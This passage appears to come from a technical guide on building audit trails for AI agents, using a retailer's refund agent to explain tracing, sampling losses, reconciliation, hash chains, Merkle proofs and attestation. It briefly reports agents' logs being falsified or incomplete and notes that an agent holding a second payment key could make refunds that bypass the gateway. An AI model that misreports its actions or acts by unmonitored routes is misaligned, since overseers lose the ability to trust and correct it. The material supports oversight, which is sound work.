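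Suppose the retailer later adds a second agent that answers customers and hands refund requests to the refund agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguishes an agent that runs inside the calling program from one that runs as a remote service. In both cases, the refund agent's spans should appear beneath the calling agent's spans.

If the first agent's software fails to send the identifier, the refund still works. Dapr's *W3C trace context overview* describes how a typical service creates a new trace identifier when a request arrives without one. The retailer then has two traces that each look complete. The refund trace starts with a span that has no parent, as if a customer had contacted the refund agent directly, so the investigator has no reason to look for a second trace. Even if she suspects one, she has to match the two by time and order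 number. With 2,000 runs a day, a run starts every 43 seconds on average, so the time alone may leave several candidates. The delegation field in the event record is a useful backup because it connects the two agents' logs without the trace identifier.

The identifier is more likely to be lost between agents run by different companies, since each company controls only its own software. Cole's *Meta Field Propagation Conventions* proposes that the Agent Client Protocol, which connects client programs to agents, should carry trace identifiers in the same `_meta` field that MCP uses. Tools could then use the same code for both protocols.

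Long pauses cause similar breaks. A refund above the limit might wait from Friday evening until a staff member approves it on Monday. The harness saves the job and exits in the meantime. On Monday a new process loads the job and, unless someone has set it up to continue the old trace, starts a new one. The approval and payment are then recorded in a different trace from the customer's message that led to them.

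To prevent this, the harness has to save the trace identifier with the job. On Monday it can continue the old trace or start a new one that links to it, which OpenTelemetry's format allows. A new trace is usually more practical, because many monitoring tools are designed for traces that last seconds or minutes. The retailer should also write its own identifier, such as the run number, in every span. For long jobs on a tool server, MCP now requires the server to return a handle, which the client uses to check progress. The harness should save this handle with the job and in the event record, because the July version removed the command that listed a server's open jobs, and a harness that loses the handle can't look it up there.

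### Why debugging traces are not an audit trail

Even with every identifier in place, the retailer could find that it has no trace of the 1,900-euro refund, because tracing systems keep only a fraction of the data. That fraction is enough for an engineer looking for slow or faulty code.

Sampling loses the most trace data. Snowflake, which sells storage for monitoring data, notes that agents' traces are longer than those of ordinary applications, with more and larger spans, and that teams often sample or drop data to limit the cost. Suppose the retailer keeps a random 10 per cent of runs, about 200 a day. An engineer can still work out how long a model call usually takes, but an investigator who needs the trace of run 187 has a 90 per cent chance of finding it missing.

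Now suppose the wrong limit led to excessive refunds in three runs. If the sampler draws independently for each, the chance that it keeps none of them is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73 per cent. The chance that it keeps all three is one in a thousand. For *n* affected runs, the chance of having no trace at all is 0.9ⁿ, which doesn't fall below 5 per cent until *n* reaches 29. At 1,900 euros each, the retailer would have paid out 55,100 euros by then. A lost identifier makes matters worse, because the sampler treats the two halves of the run as separate traces and keeps both only once in a hundred times.

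Instead of sampling at random, some systems wait until a trace has finished and keep those with errors or long delays. The refund had neither, and Snowflake notes that agents in general can complete a request without an error and still get it wrong. The retailer could add a rule to keep every refund above 200 euros, if it has turned on recording of amounts. Such a rule finds only what its author expected, so it would miss ten refunds of 190 euros to the same customer.

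Spans can go missing even when the retailer keeps every trace. To avoid slowing down the agent, tracing libraries commonly queue finished spans in memory and send them in batches, discarding spans when the queue is full. Queues tend to fill when the receiving server is down or when a program produces spans unusually fast, as an agent stuck in a loop does, so spans are likely to be lost when something is going wrong. Libraries also tend to send a span only after it has ended. If the harness crashes after the payment company has accepted the refund but before the reply arrives, the money has gone but no span records the refund. The agent's own span, which would have ended last, is also missing, so the monitoring tool displays a few spans whose parent doesn't exist.

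The traces that survive aren't kept for long. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. A customer or a bank may well raise a dispute after the shorter period ends. If the system keeps traces for seven days, a refund that waits nine days for approval resumes after the first half of its trace has been deleted. Before traces expire, an administrator can usually edit or delete them.

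### A separate path for audit events

The retailer can keep sampling traces for its engineers and have the harness send event records for every run, sampled or not, to the audit store by a separate route. The records must not pass through the tracing queue, or some will be lost, as traces are. The harness should also write a short entry for each payment before sending it. If the program then crashes, the investigator will find a payment entry with no result and know to ask the payment company.

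Each event record gains two fields, the trace identifier and the span identifier. Together they take up 24 bytes in binary form, or 1.4 MB a day at 60,000 records a day. AWS also includes the trace identifier in the standard fields of an agent's log, and advises separate log streams for debugging and compliance.

The two paths work together because the harness creates a trace identifier even for a run that the sampler drops. It sends the identifier on, with 00 in the last field of the header, so the order system and the payment service can write it into their own audit records. The investigator copies the identifier from record 24 and searches all three stores for it. If run 187 is among the 10 per cent that the sampler kept, she also gets the detailed timings.

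OpenTelemetry's conventions provide for part of this second path. A library may offer a hook, which lets developers attach their own code to receive the instructions, inputs and outputs of each model call along with its span. OpenTelemetry recommends that libraries run the hook regardless of the sampling decision, so the retailer could use it to save the text of model calls from all 2,000 daily runs. The hook covers only model calls, so the harness still has to record the policy check, any approval and the payment. The hook can also change the text before the span stores it, for example to remove a customer's name. The retailer should compute the hash before any such change, or the hash will match a text that the model never received.

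## Where to capture records and how to notice missing ones

The harness makes the refund agent's model calls, runs the policy check and sends the payments, so it is the obvious place to record these actions, and in most systems the only one. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) used a language model to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. If such a harness fails to record a payment, the investigator has no second record to check. The retailer therefore has to decide where else to record the agent's actions and how to compare the records.

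### What each capture point sees

A capture point is a place in a system where software makes an event record. The refund agent has six. In small agents the first two are often the same, because one program contains the harness, the tools and the recorder.

| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses | Who could alter or bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | Calls that go through the recording library, with their arguments | Programs that a tool starts; calls the developer forgot to include | Any tool or add-on in the same process; the developer |
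| The harness | Model calls, policy checks, approvals, the payment request and the reply | What a tool or outside service does after receiving a request | Anyone who can change the harness's code or settings |
| A gateway in front of the tools | Every tool call sent through it, with exact arguments and result | The customer's message and the model's other input; calls by another route | The gateway's administrators; anyone with a second payment key |
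| The receiving service | What took effect, such as the amount paid and when | Requests that never reached it; the reason for a payment | The service's own staff; an agent that uses a different service |
| The operating system and network | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | The purpose of an action; work on other machines | The machine's administrator; code that runs elsewhere |
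| The model provider | The text sent to the model and its replies | Whether a requested payment happened | The provider; a harness that calls another provider's model |

A recorder inside the agent's own process is the easiest to install. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a Python package that a developer can add to an agent with one line of code. Such a recorder misses whatever happens after a tool starts another program, and *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command is enough to escape it. The agent's tools may also be able to change the log. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite.

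A harness that keeps its tools in a closed-off environment protects its log better, but it can still omit events. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records in 19 of 28 runs with one model, although each record looked complete. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for METR and Redwood Research, found falsified tool-call records in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts examined from the July 2026 incident, or about 7 per cent.

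A company that buys a finished assistant has to rely on the supplier to record what the assistant does. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that until August 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could use a file without naming it in the customer's audit log. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the file names were present when Office 365 IT Pros tested Microsoft's fix.

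A gateway is a separate program that stands between the agent and its tools, forwards each call and records it. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design, places recorders at five points that an agent has to pass through to act: model calls, tool calls, messages to other agents, writes to memory and delegation. These recorders capture only what passes through them. If the refund agent holds the payment key, it can call the payment company directly, so the retailer should give the key only to the gateway.

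Recording at the operating-system level does not depend on the agent's code. AgentSight uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. It records the programs an agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes, and reads the model traffic before encryption and after decryption. Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9 per cent across three programming jobs. But raw system events are numerous and hard to interpret. One test attack produced 521, which AgentSight merged into 37 by linking the model's replies to the actions that followed. Without the decrypted text, a refund of 190 euros and a refund of 1,900 look the same in the system records, since each appears only as an encrypted connection to the payment company.

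The model provider may hold a useful copy of the conversation. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and every copy matched byte for byte the log they had kept outside the harness. A retailer should check that such copies exist before relying on them. Customers reported in November 2025, in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Unable to see any log entries in OpenAI Dashboard*, that new logs had stopped appearing even though their calls still worked.

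### Which two records to compare

Two records can be used to check each other only if no single fault or person can change both in the same way. For refunds, the best pair is the harness's record and the payment company's. The harness can record which message, limit and approval led to a refund, and the payment company records what it paid. The retailer cannot edit the payment company's records, and the payment company has no reason to hide a refund that the agent did not report.

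Comparing the harness's records with the gateway's is a weaker check. It would reveal records that the harness dropped, provided different staff control the two programs. But the retailer owns both, so a customer in a dispute would still have to trust the retailer.

The model provider's copy cannot replace the payment company's, because a harness can give the model the same false information that it writes in the log. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with programming tasks. In 14 runs, they set their software to change a failed test result into a pass before the model or the record received it, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. A separate log of the programs that ran still held the test's failure code, and it exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. If the retailer's harness reported a refund of 190 euros to the model and the log while sending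 1,900, the provider's copy would also show the wrong figure.

### Why an intact log can still be incomplete

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that an agent's own log is not enough to settle some claims. For example, suppose an agent makes two large refunds on Monday, both with approval, and logs both. On Tuesday it does the same, but also makes a third large refund without approval and doesn't log it. The two logs are the same except for the date, so any check that uses only the log must give the same result for both days. If that result is "staff approved every large refund", it is wrong for Tuesday.

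Hashes and locked storage don't help, because on Tuesday there was no third entry to hash or lock. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to aider, a programming agent, and then making aider write false records. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but a log kept outside the harness revealed the false records every time.

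A witness is an outside party that stores the number of records in a log and the latest hash. This exposes the deletion of records the witness has already counted, but not the omission of a refund that was never logged. A witness therefore can't prove that nothing is missing, although Help Net Security presents it as the way to do so.

Careful reading doesn't help much either. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked language models and people to judge both versions. One model flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals as altered. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered records but also 42 per cent of the originals. People judging in groups of three flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the originals.

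### Recording the intention before the action

The harness should write two entries for each payment. The first is the short entry it writes before the payment in case it crashes, which records the intended payment with the order number, the amount and a reference that the harness generates. The harness waits for the audit store to confirm that it has saved this entry, then sends the payment with the same reference. When the payment company replies, the harness records the outcome in the second entry.

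If the log records an intention but no outcome, the result is unknown. The harness may have crashed before it sent the request, or the payment may have gone through and the reply been lost. Sending the refund again could pay the customer twice, so the harness should first check the reference with the payment company. A payment with no recorded intention is more alarming, because either someone paid by another route or the audit store lost an entry it had confirmed.

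Recording the intended payment before sending it also limits selective recording, because the harness writes the entry before anyone knows whether the payment will fail or lead to a complaint. This works only if the same program writes the entry and sends the payment. A second program with its own payment key can still pay without writing an entry.

### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

The simplest way to detect lost records is to number them. If the audit store receives records 23 and 25 of a run but not 24, it can raise an alert. HANSARD gives every channel its own series of numbers, so a missing tool-call record leaves a gap in the tool-call series. The recorder must assign the number when the event happens. If the audit store numbers the records as they arrive, a record lost on the way leaves no gap.

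Numbering fails to reveal two kinds of missing records. If the recorder fails after record 24, the series ends there, and the reader cannot tell whether the recorder broke or the run finished. An event that the recorder never detected also leaves no gap, because it never received a number. SWE-agent's records would have had no gaps, because the harness wasn't designed to record the refused replies.

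Heartbeats deal with the first of these. A heartbeat is a short message that the recorder sends at a fixed interval, say once a minute, even when the agent is idle. It should include the number of the last record. If that number is 25 and the store has only 24 records, one is missing. If no heartbeat arrives for three minutes, someone should check the recorder. At one a minute, each recorder adds 1,440 messages a day to the retailer's 60,000 records. The heartbeats have to travel by the same route as the records, or they may keep arriving after the records have stopped.

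### How OpenAI lost its audit records

OpenAI lost audit records from its API Platform for about three months before it discovered the fault. The records covered administrative events such as creating a key or removing a user. In November 2025, OpenAI split one large service into several smaller ones, and one of the new services lacked the correct value for an environment variable that it needed to publish audit records. The service continued to handle customers' requests but dropped the records of them. OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of audit records, and a second, unrelated fault disrupted the monitoring.

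A customer noticed the missing records before OpenAI did. OpenAI opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on 19 February 2026 and deployed a fix at 19:04. The fault had affected 18 types of event, concerning keys, service accounts, invitations, organisation settings, projects, users and rate limits. Recovering the lost records was much harder than fixing the fault. On 20 February OpenAI asked Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a detailed history of changes to the database, but Azure had none, and OpenAI's internal copies of those changes were incomplete.

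On 22 February, OpenAI began a partial backfill, rebuilding old records from other data. For six kinds of update, it could reconstruct only the latest change to each item. The rebuilt records for all 18 event types lacked the actor field, which identifies the user or key behind an event and, for a user's session, the IP address. A customer investigating a suspicious key might therefore learn that someone had created it but not who.

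OpenAI has since begun monitoring each event type for unexpected drops in volume and is storing actor details in its main database as a second source. It advises affected customers to consult their own identity and change-management logs for the missing period.

The retailer, too, should count each type of record separately. If every run produces one policy-check record, a fault that stops these records removes 2,000 a day, only 3.3 per cent of the total of 60,000. A drop that small would probably look like an ordinary slow day and not trigger an alert on the total, but the fall from 2,000 to zero would trigger an alert on policy checks.

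Rare events need a different method. Suppose the retailer changes its refund policy three times a week on average, at random times. The chance of a day without any change is e^(−3/7), or about 65 per cent, so a day without records is little evidence that any are missing. Even a whole week without a change would happen about 5 per cent of the time. The retailer can instead make a harmless test change every night and check that its record reaches the audit store.

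### Matching refunds with payments

None of these alerts can detect a refund that the recorder missed. To find one, the retailer has to reconcile its records by comparing the agent's log of refunds with the payment company's list. If the log shows 1,203 refunds for one day and the list shows 1,204, the totals reveal a problem. But the totals could also match when the log is wrong, for example if it omits one refund and includes another that never happened. The comparison should therefore match individual refunds by reference, amount and currency.

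The comparison also has to run in both directions. A payment without a matching record points to an omission, while a record without a matching payment may describe a refund that failed or that somebody invented. Zhao and colleagues note that auditors of company accounts run the same two tests, called completeness and occurrence.

Including the amount tests the quality of the records as well as their number. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes action coverage, which measures whether the relevant actions appear in the log, from record fidelity, which measures whether each entry has enough fields to reconstruct the action. A log that listed every refund but omitted the amounts would have high coverage but low fidelity.

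In one test, Dai and colleagues fixed the matching rules before the runs began, and the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, even with the exceptions they had planned. Adding more exceptions after reading the records reduced this to one. Both tests used programming tasks of at most seven minutes. Refunds should be easier to match because they have reference numbers, although the retailer will still need exceptions, such as one for a refund sent just before midnight that the payment company books the next day.

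The researchers also gave a language model their rules and asked it to add false entries that the comparison would miss. The comparison caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text but missed all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. They fixed this by allowing each entry in the outside log to match only once. The retailer needs the same rule, or two logged refunds of 190 euros could both match a single payment.

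An unmatched payment does not identify its sender. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the records are not enough to determine which happened. The same problem affects the refund agent because it pays with the finance department's key. The retailer can distinguish the agent's refunds from those made by clerks by giving the agent its own key.

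Reconciliation would not have flagged the refund in run 187, because both lists show 1,900 euros. But it would make the investigator's search for unapproved refunds more reliable. One unapproved refund is enough to disprove a claim that staff approve every large refund, as Zhao and colleagues point out, but supporting it requires evidence that the list is complete.

### When the log stops working

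If the audit store is unavailable, the retailer must either stop the agent or let it act without a record. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys for other software, refuses to respond to requests when none of its audit logs can record them. It does this so that an intruder can't disable the log, for example by filling a disk or blocking a connection, and then act unrecorded. The drawback is that a logging failure can halt the whole service. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* warns that a network outage at the log can stop Vault from responding.

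A one-hour logging outage affects about 83 of the refund agent's runs. If the agent stops, up to 83 customers wait longer for an answer. If it continues and every run pays the intended maximum of 200 euros, 16,600 euros leave the account without a record. With the limit wrongly set to 2,000 euros, as on the night of run 187, the total could reach 166,000 euros. The retailer can make up for a late refund, so the agent should stop paying when it cannot record the payment it intends to make.

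The agent can still read messages, look up orders and tell customers that their refund will take longer, provided that the harness keeps records of these actions on its own disk and sends them later. The disk copy needs a size limit, and the harness should stop the agent when the copy reaches it. A second audit store in another location would make stoppages rarer, because the harness needs only one working store to save the intention.

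The harness should also set a time limit for each write, because some failures produce no error message and would otherwise leave it waiting for a confirmation that never comes. Once the log is working again, the retailer should record when the outage began and ended, and reconcile that period with the payment company's list first.

When logging fails, the case for letting an AI system continue is stronger if pausing it would do more harm than a missing record. For example, an agent that warns engineers about an overheating machine should probably send the warning even if it cannot log it. Developers should make this choice for each type of action before an outage, when nobody is under pressure to keep the service running.

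### Proving which gateway ran

The retailer may publish the code of its gateway, but an outsider cannot see whether the retailer actually runs that code. Remote attestation addresses this problem. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer that even the machine's administrator cannot read or change. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for guardrails, which are programs that screen an agent's actions or answers. The same steps would work for a payment gateway:

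1. When the gateway's program loads, the TEE computes a hash of it, called the measurement *m*.
2. For an input *x* and a result *r*, the program computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). The TEE signs a statement containing *m* and *d*.
3. The outsider computes the expected measurement from the published code and the hash from her own copies of *x* and *r*. She compares both with the statement and checks the signature against the key of the cloud provider or chip maker.

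Jin and colleagues modified the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the agent's response in another 100. The check detected every change. Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and responses 25 to 38 per cent slower, and each signed statement added a tenth of a second. The server they used cost $0.192 an hour, or about $1,680 for a year of continuous use. An ordinary server that could run the same agent cost $0.0104 an hour, or about $91 a year. A retailer with 2,000 runs a day could easily afford the more expensive server.

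The signed statement shows which program ran, but that program can still make mistakes. One guardrail in the tests caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content. A flaw in the measured program could also let the agent run commands inside the protected area. If the gateway reads its refund limit from a settings file that the measurement does not cover, the statement would look the same whether the limit was 200 euros or 2,000.

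An outsider must also trust the companies behind the technology. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that a successful check is evidence that a genuine TEE started with approved software. The strength of that evidence depends on the TEE's design, the hardware maker's attestation service and whether the list of approved software is up to date.

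*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent with a valid attestation can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing. If one of those tools can reach the payment company with another key, the agent can make refunds that bypass the gateway. The gateway will have no record of them, though it will continue to produce valid statements for the refunds it handles. The retailer would find the refunds that bypassed the gateway only in the payment company's list, and only if it checks the refunds made with every key it has issued.

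## Making alterations detectable

Suppose record 24 of run 187 reached the audit store intact and gives the refund limit that night as 2,000 euros. If an employee later changes this figure to 200, it will look as if the harness failed to enforce its own limit. The payment company's list doesn't reveal the change, because it contains payments but no limits. The retailer can detect the change only if the edited record no longer matches something else in the log or outside it.

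Editing is one of five ways to falsify a log. The employee could also delete a record, such as the customer's message, or reorder records so that a late approval seems to come before the payment. He could cut off the end of the log so that the run appears to stop at record 23. The retailer itself could keep two versions, showing the payment company a limit of 2,000 euros and the model's supplier a limit of 200. Cryptographers call this equivocation, or a fork. It is the hardest of the five to detect because each version can be flawless when read alone.

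### A hash chain and how to rewrite it

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. Bindschaedler and colleagues write this as

e_i.prev = H(e_(i−1)),

where e_i is the record at position i and H is a hash function, in their case SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes. The hash of record 23 covers the link stored inside record 23, so it depends indirectly on every earlier record too.

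The table follows eight records of run 187, of which the fifth is the refund. It uses made-up hashes of four characters.

| Record | Original hash | Someone edits record 24 | Someone edits record 24 and rewrites 25 to 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3f1a | 3f1a | 3f1a |
| 21 | 90c7 | 90c7 | 90c7 |
| 22 | b25e | b25e | b25e |
| 23 | 07d4 | 07d4 | 07d4 |
| 24 | e81b | **5c39** | **5c39** |
| 25 | 46af | 46af | **a1d0** |
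| 26 | d973 | d973 | **2e68** |
| 27 | 1cb8 | 1cb8 | **f704** |

After the simple edit, record 24 hashes to 5c39, but record 25 still contains the old hash, e81b. Anyone who checks the chain finds a broken link between the two. Deleting record 24 or swapping it with a neighbour also breaks a link.

A more careful forger replaces e81b in record 25 with 5c39. This changes the hash of record 25 to a1d0, so he puts a1d0 in record 26 and updates each later record in the same way. Every link then matches. Anyone who holds the whole chain can do this, because the hash function is public and requires no secret. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, preparing and chaining a record took a median of 48 microseconds. At that speed, the retailer could rewrite a day's 60,000 records in about three seconds and a year's in about 18 minutes.

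The rewriting changes the last hash, called the head of the chain, from 1cb8 to f704, so anyone who wrote down 1cb8 beforehand can tell that the log has changed. To notice a missing ending, that person also needs the number of records, or at least the position of that hash. A forger can edit or remove record 27 without breaking a link because no later record contains its hash.

The retailer also has to decide where each chain starts. In Sharif's draft format, every session has its own chain, and the link in its first record is empty. If the retailer treated each run as a session, it could delete all 30 records of run 187 without breaking the other 1,999 chains from that day. The runs therefore need to be linked to each other as well.

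Hashes depend on the exact bytes of a record, so a harmless change in formatting can cause a false alarm. The figures "1900.0" and "1900.00" mean the same amount but have different hashes, and a program that opens and saves a record may change the order of its fields. The recorder and the verifier therefore have to agree on one exact way of writing each record. Sharif uses a standard form of JSON for this, while Bindschaedler and colleagues use a strict form of CBOR, a compact binary format.

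### Keys that change after every record

A message authentication code is a fingerprint that nobody can compute without a secret key. If the recorder uses these codes instead of plain hashes, an employee who can edit the log but cannot read the key can no longer rewrite the later records to match an altered one. Bernstein's *HMAC-chained audit log*, a guide for operators of a program that coordinates agents' tasks, tells them to keep the key off the disk that holds the log. On most systems, the program will not start if other users of the machine can read the key file.

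Protecting log records with a secret key fails if an intruder takes over the recorder. The recorder must hold the key to write its next record, so the intruder can use that key to rewrite all the earlier ones.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved this problem by changing the key after every record. The logging machine first shares a starting key, A_0, with a trusted machine elsewhere. Leaving out the encryption that they also include, the logging machine then does the following for each record D_j:

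1. It extends the hash chain: Y_j = H(Y_(j−1), D_j).
2. It computes an authentication code for the new chain value with the current key, Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j), and stores it with the record.
3. It computes the next key, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and erases A_j.

An intruder who arrives after record 24 finds only the key A_25. He cannot reverse the hash function to recover A_24, so he cannot make a valid code for an altered record 24. He can delete the record but not replace it, and the trusted machine, which can compute every key from A_0, will detect the gap when it next checks the log. To expose a missing ending, the logging machine finishes each log with a closing record and erases its last key. An intruder who arrives later and cuts off the end cannot produce a new closing record. This scheme has forward security, which means that stealing the current key does not help anyone forge earlier records.

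Forward security does not protect records written after the takeover. If the intruder arrived at 02:10, he held the right key when the harness wrote record 24 at 02:14, so that record could be false. An investigator who suspects a takeover therefore has to establish when it happened before relying on the record.

Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a fast and reliable connection does not need their scheme, since it can send each record to the trusted machine immediately. The retailer's harness has such a connection, and already waits for the audit store to confirm an intended payment before it sends the money. Changing keys would still help when the audit store is down and the harness keeps its less urgent records on its own disk.

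None of this is enough for a customer in a dispute with the retailer. Anyone who knows A_0 can compute every key and forge the whole log, and in most companies both machines have the same owner. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography, in which one key makes signatures and another only verifies them, so an outsider can check the log without being able to forge it. But the retailer generates the signing keys, and outsiders cannot see whether it erased the old ones.

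Schneier and Kelsey suggest another measure that does constrain the owner but requires a second party. Two machines periodically exchange their latest chain values, and each records the other's value in its own log. If the retailer did this with its payment company, it could not rewrite its log without contradicting a value in the payment company's log.

### Proving one record without showing the rest

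Suppose the retailer has given an outsider the head of its hash chain, and a customer's lawyer wants to check record 24 against it. She needs a hash for every record between that one and the head. Crosby and Wallach calculate in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that checking a record in a log of 80 million events takes an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 MB.

A Merkle tree makes the proof far smaller. The program hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then pairs those, until one hash is left, called the root. For the same eight records, the tree looks like this:

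```
             root
      ┌────────┴────────┐
    20–23             24–27
  ┌───┴───┐         ┌───┴───┐
20–21   22–23     24–25   26–27
┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐
20  21  22  23    24  25  26  27
```

To prove that record 24 is in the log, the retailer gives the lawyer the record and three hashes: those of record 25, of the pair 26–27 and of the group 20–23. She hashes record 24 and joins the result with the hash of record 25 to get 24–25. Joining that with 26–27 gives 24–27, and joining that with 20–23 gives the root. If her root matches the lodged one, record 24 has not changed since the retailer lodged the root. This check is called an inclusion proof, and she can do it without seeing any other record.

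Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. The retailer's 60,000 daily records are fewer than 2¹⁶ (65,536), so a proof takes at most 16 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 512 bytes. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, a proof for a log of 80 million events took about 3 KB. The prototype processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, while the retailer averages less than one a second.

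Small errors in building the tree can undermine it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies public logs of the certificates that identify websites, adds a byte with the value 0 in front of each record before hashing it, and a byte with the value 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, a forger could present the two hashes beneath some point in the tree as a record, and the proof would still work.

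Another error arises when the number of records is not a power of two. Bindschaedler and colleagues' program fills the gap by duplicating the last record's hash, so a log of seven records has the same root as a log of eight whose last record repeats the seventh. If the seventh recorded a refund of 190 euros, the root would be the same whether the log contained one refund or two. A verifier could detect the copy by checking a sequence number in each record, but avoiding duplication altogether is safer. Laurie and colleagues split the list at the largest power of two below its length, and Bernstein's program moves an unpaired hash up a level unchanged.

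Crosby and Wallach also extend the tree to support searches. Each point in the tree stores an extra value computed from the records beneath it, and its hash covers that value. In one of their examples, a bank stores the largest transaction beneath each point. The retailer could do the same with refunds. An auditor who asks for every refund above 200 euros would then receive the matching records, plus proof that the omitted parts of the tree contain no refund above that amount. If the retailer hid record 24, the auditor could detect the omission from the maximum stored above it. The proof covers only refunds that were logged, and the retailer has to choose the searchable values before it starts the log.

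### Proving that the old records are still there

Each root fixes one version of the log, but two roots alone do not show whether the newer log still contains the older one. The retailer could alter record 24 overnight, build a new tree and submit a new root.

A consistency proof prevents this. Suppose an outside witness received one root when the log ended at record 25 and receives another when it ends at record 27. With the new root, the retailer sends three hashes, covering records 20–23, 24–25 and 26–27. The witness joins 20–23 with 24–25 and should get the old root. Then it joins 24–25 with 26–27, joins 20–23 with the result, and should get the new root. If the retailer changed record 24 in the meantime, no three hashes can satisfy both checks. According to Laurie and colleagues, a proof for n records takes at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For 60,000 records, that is 17 hashes, or 544 bytes,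 and the witness never needs to read a record.

Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident if its owner knows that nobody will examine a given root, since he can then alter the records behind it without risk. In their design, everyone who receives a root passes it on to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. Sharing roots also exposes forks. If the payment company and the model's supplier compare their roots for the same number of records and find a difference, the retailer has shown them different logs.

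Bindschaedler and colleagues use a simpler arrangement. They build a separate tree for each batch of 100 records and then link the batches in a chain:

R_t = H(M_t ∥ R_(t−1)).

M_t is the root of the tree for batch t, R_(t−1) is the previous batch's chained root, and ∥ means joining the two end to end. The first batch uses 32 zero bytes in place of R_(t−1). Only R_t leaves the company. If the retailer deletes a whole batch, the next chained root no longer matches the value computed from the one before it.

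The retailer's 60,000 daily records fill 600 batches. To link a disputed batch to the latest R, an outsider who holds only that R needs the root of every later batch, or about 19 KB for each day that has passed. That is more than a single growing tree requires, but still a small amount of data.

### Who should hold the root

All of these proofs end in a comparison with a root hash, so they are only as trustworthy as whoever keeps that hash. Who should keep it depends on who might want to falsify the log and who has to be convinced that nobody did.

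| Keeper of the root | What the reader has to trust | Dispute it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer, in a separate department | The staff who control the roots | Whether an employee without access to the roots changed a record | The retailer can replace the log and the roots together |
| A cloud provider | The provider and its signing key | Whether the retailer's staff altered the provider's logs | No help in a dispute with the provider |
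| A timestamping authority | The authority's key and clock | Whether a record existed by a certain time | The authority will stamp two conflicting versions |
| A transparency log | The log's operator, unless readers compare its roots | Whether two business partners received the same root | The log can show different versions of itself |
| A hosted witness | The witness | Whether the retailer shortened or rewrote its log | Both sides have to accept the witness |
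| A public blockchain | That the network stays available and does not reverse entries | A dispute between organisations that never agreed on a third party | Fees, and the retailer must still hand over the record |

AWS, a cloud provider, keeps a log of activity in each customer's account through its CloudTrail service. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, CloudTrail produces a digest file every hour that lists the log files delivered in that hour and their SHA-256 hashes. Each digest also contains the previous digest's signature, and AWS signs the new digest with its own private key. CloudTrail issues a digest even for an hour without activity, so an employee who deletes one cannot claim that it is missing because nothing happened. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* claims that this makes it computationally infeasible to change the logs without detection. That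 claim is reasonable for the customer's staff, who don't have the signing key, but AWS could sign a false digest itself.

The digests cover only CloudTrail's own files. They could help the investigator find out who changed the permissions on the audit store, but the refund records need their own protection. An administrator can also turn the digests off. If they are off from noon on 2 January to noon on 10 January, AWS creates none for the log files delivered in those eight days, and the first new digest does not link to the old ones. The break is visible, but nobody can use the digests to check the files from the gap. AWS's own checking command checks only log files listed in a digest.

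A timestamping authority receives a hash and returns a signed statement of when the hash arrived. Sharif's draft has an optional field for such a timestamp, as a defence against someone who sets the recorder's clock back. If the retailer has the root of each batch stamped, it cannot write record 24 a month later and claim that the record dates from September. But it could prepare two versions in September, have both stamped and choose between them later.

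Certificate Transparency shows that a published log still requires trust. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log can show different clients inconsistent views, and that users should therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Clients could address this by comparing views, but the specification does not define how.

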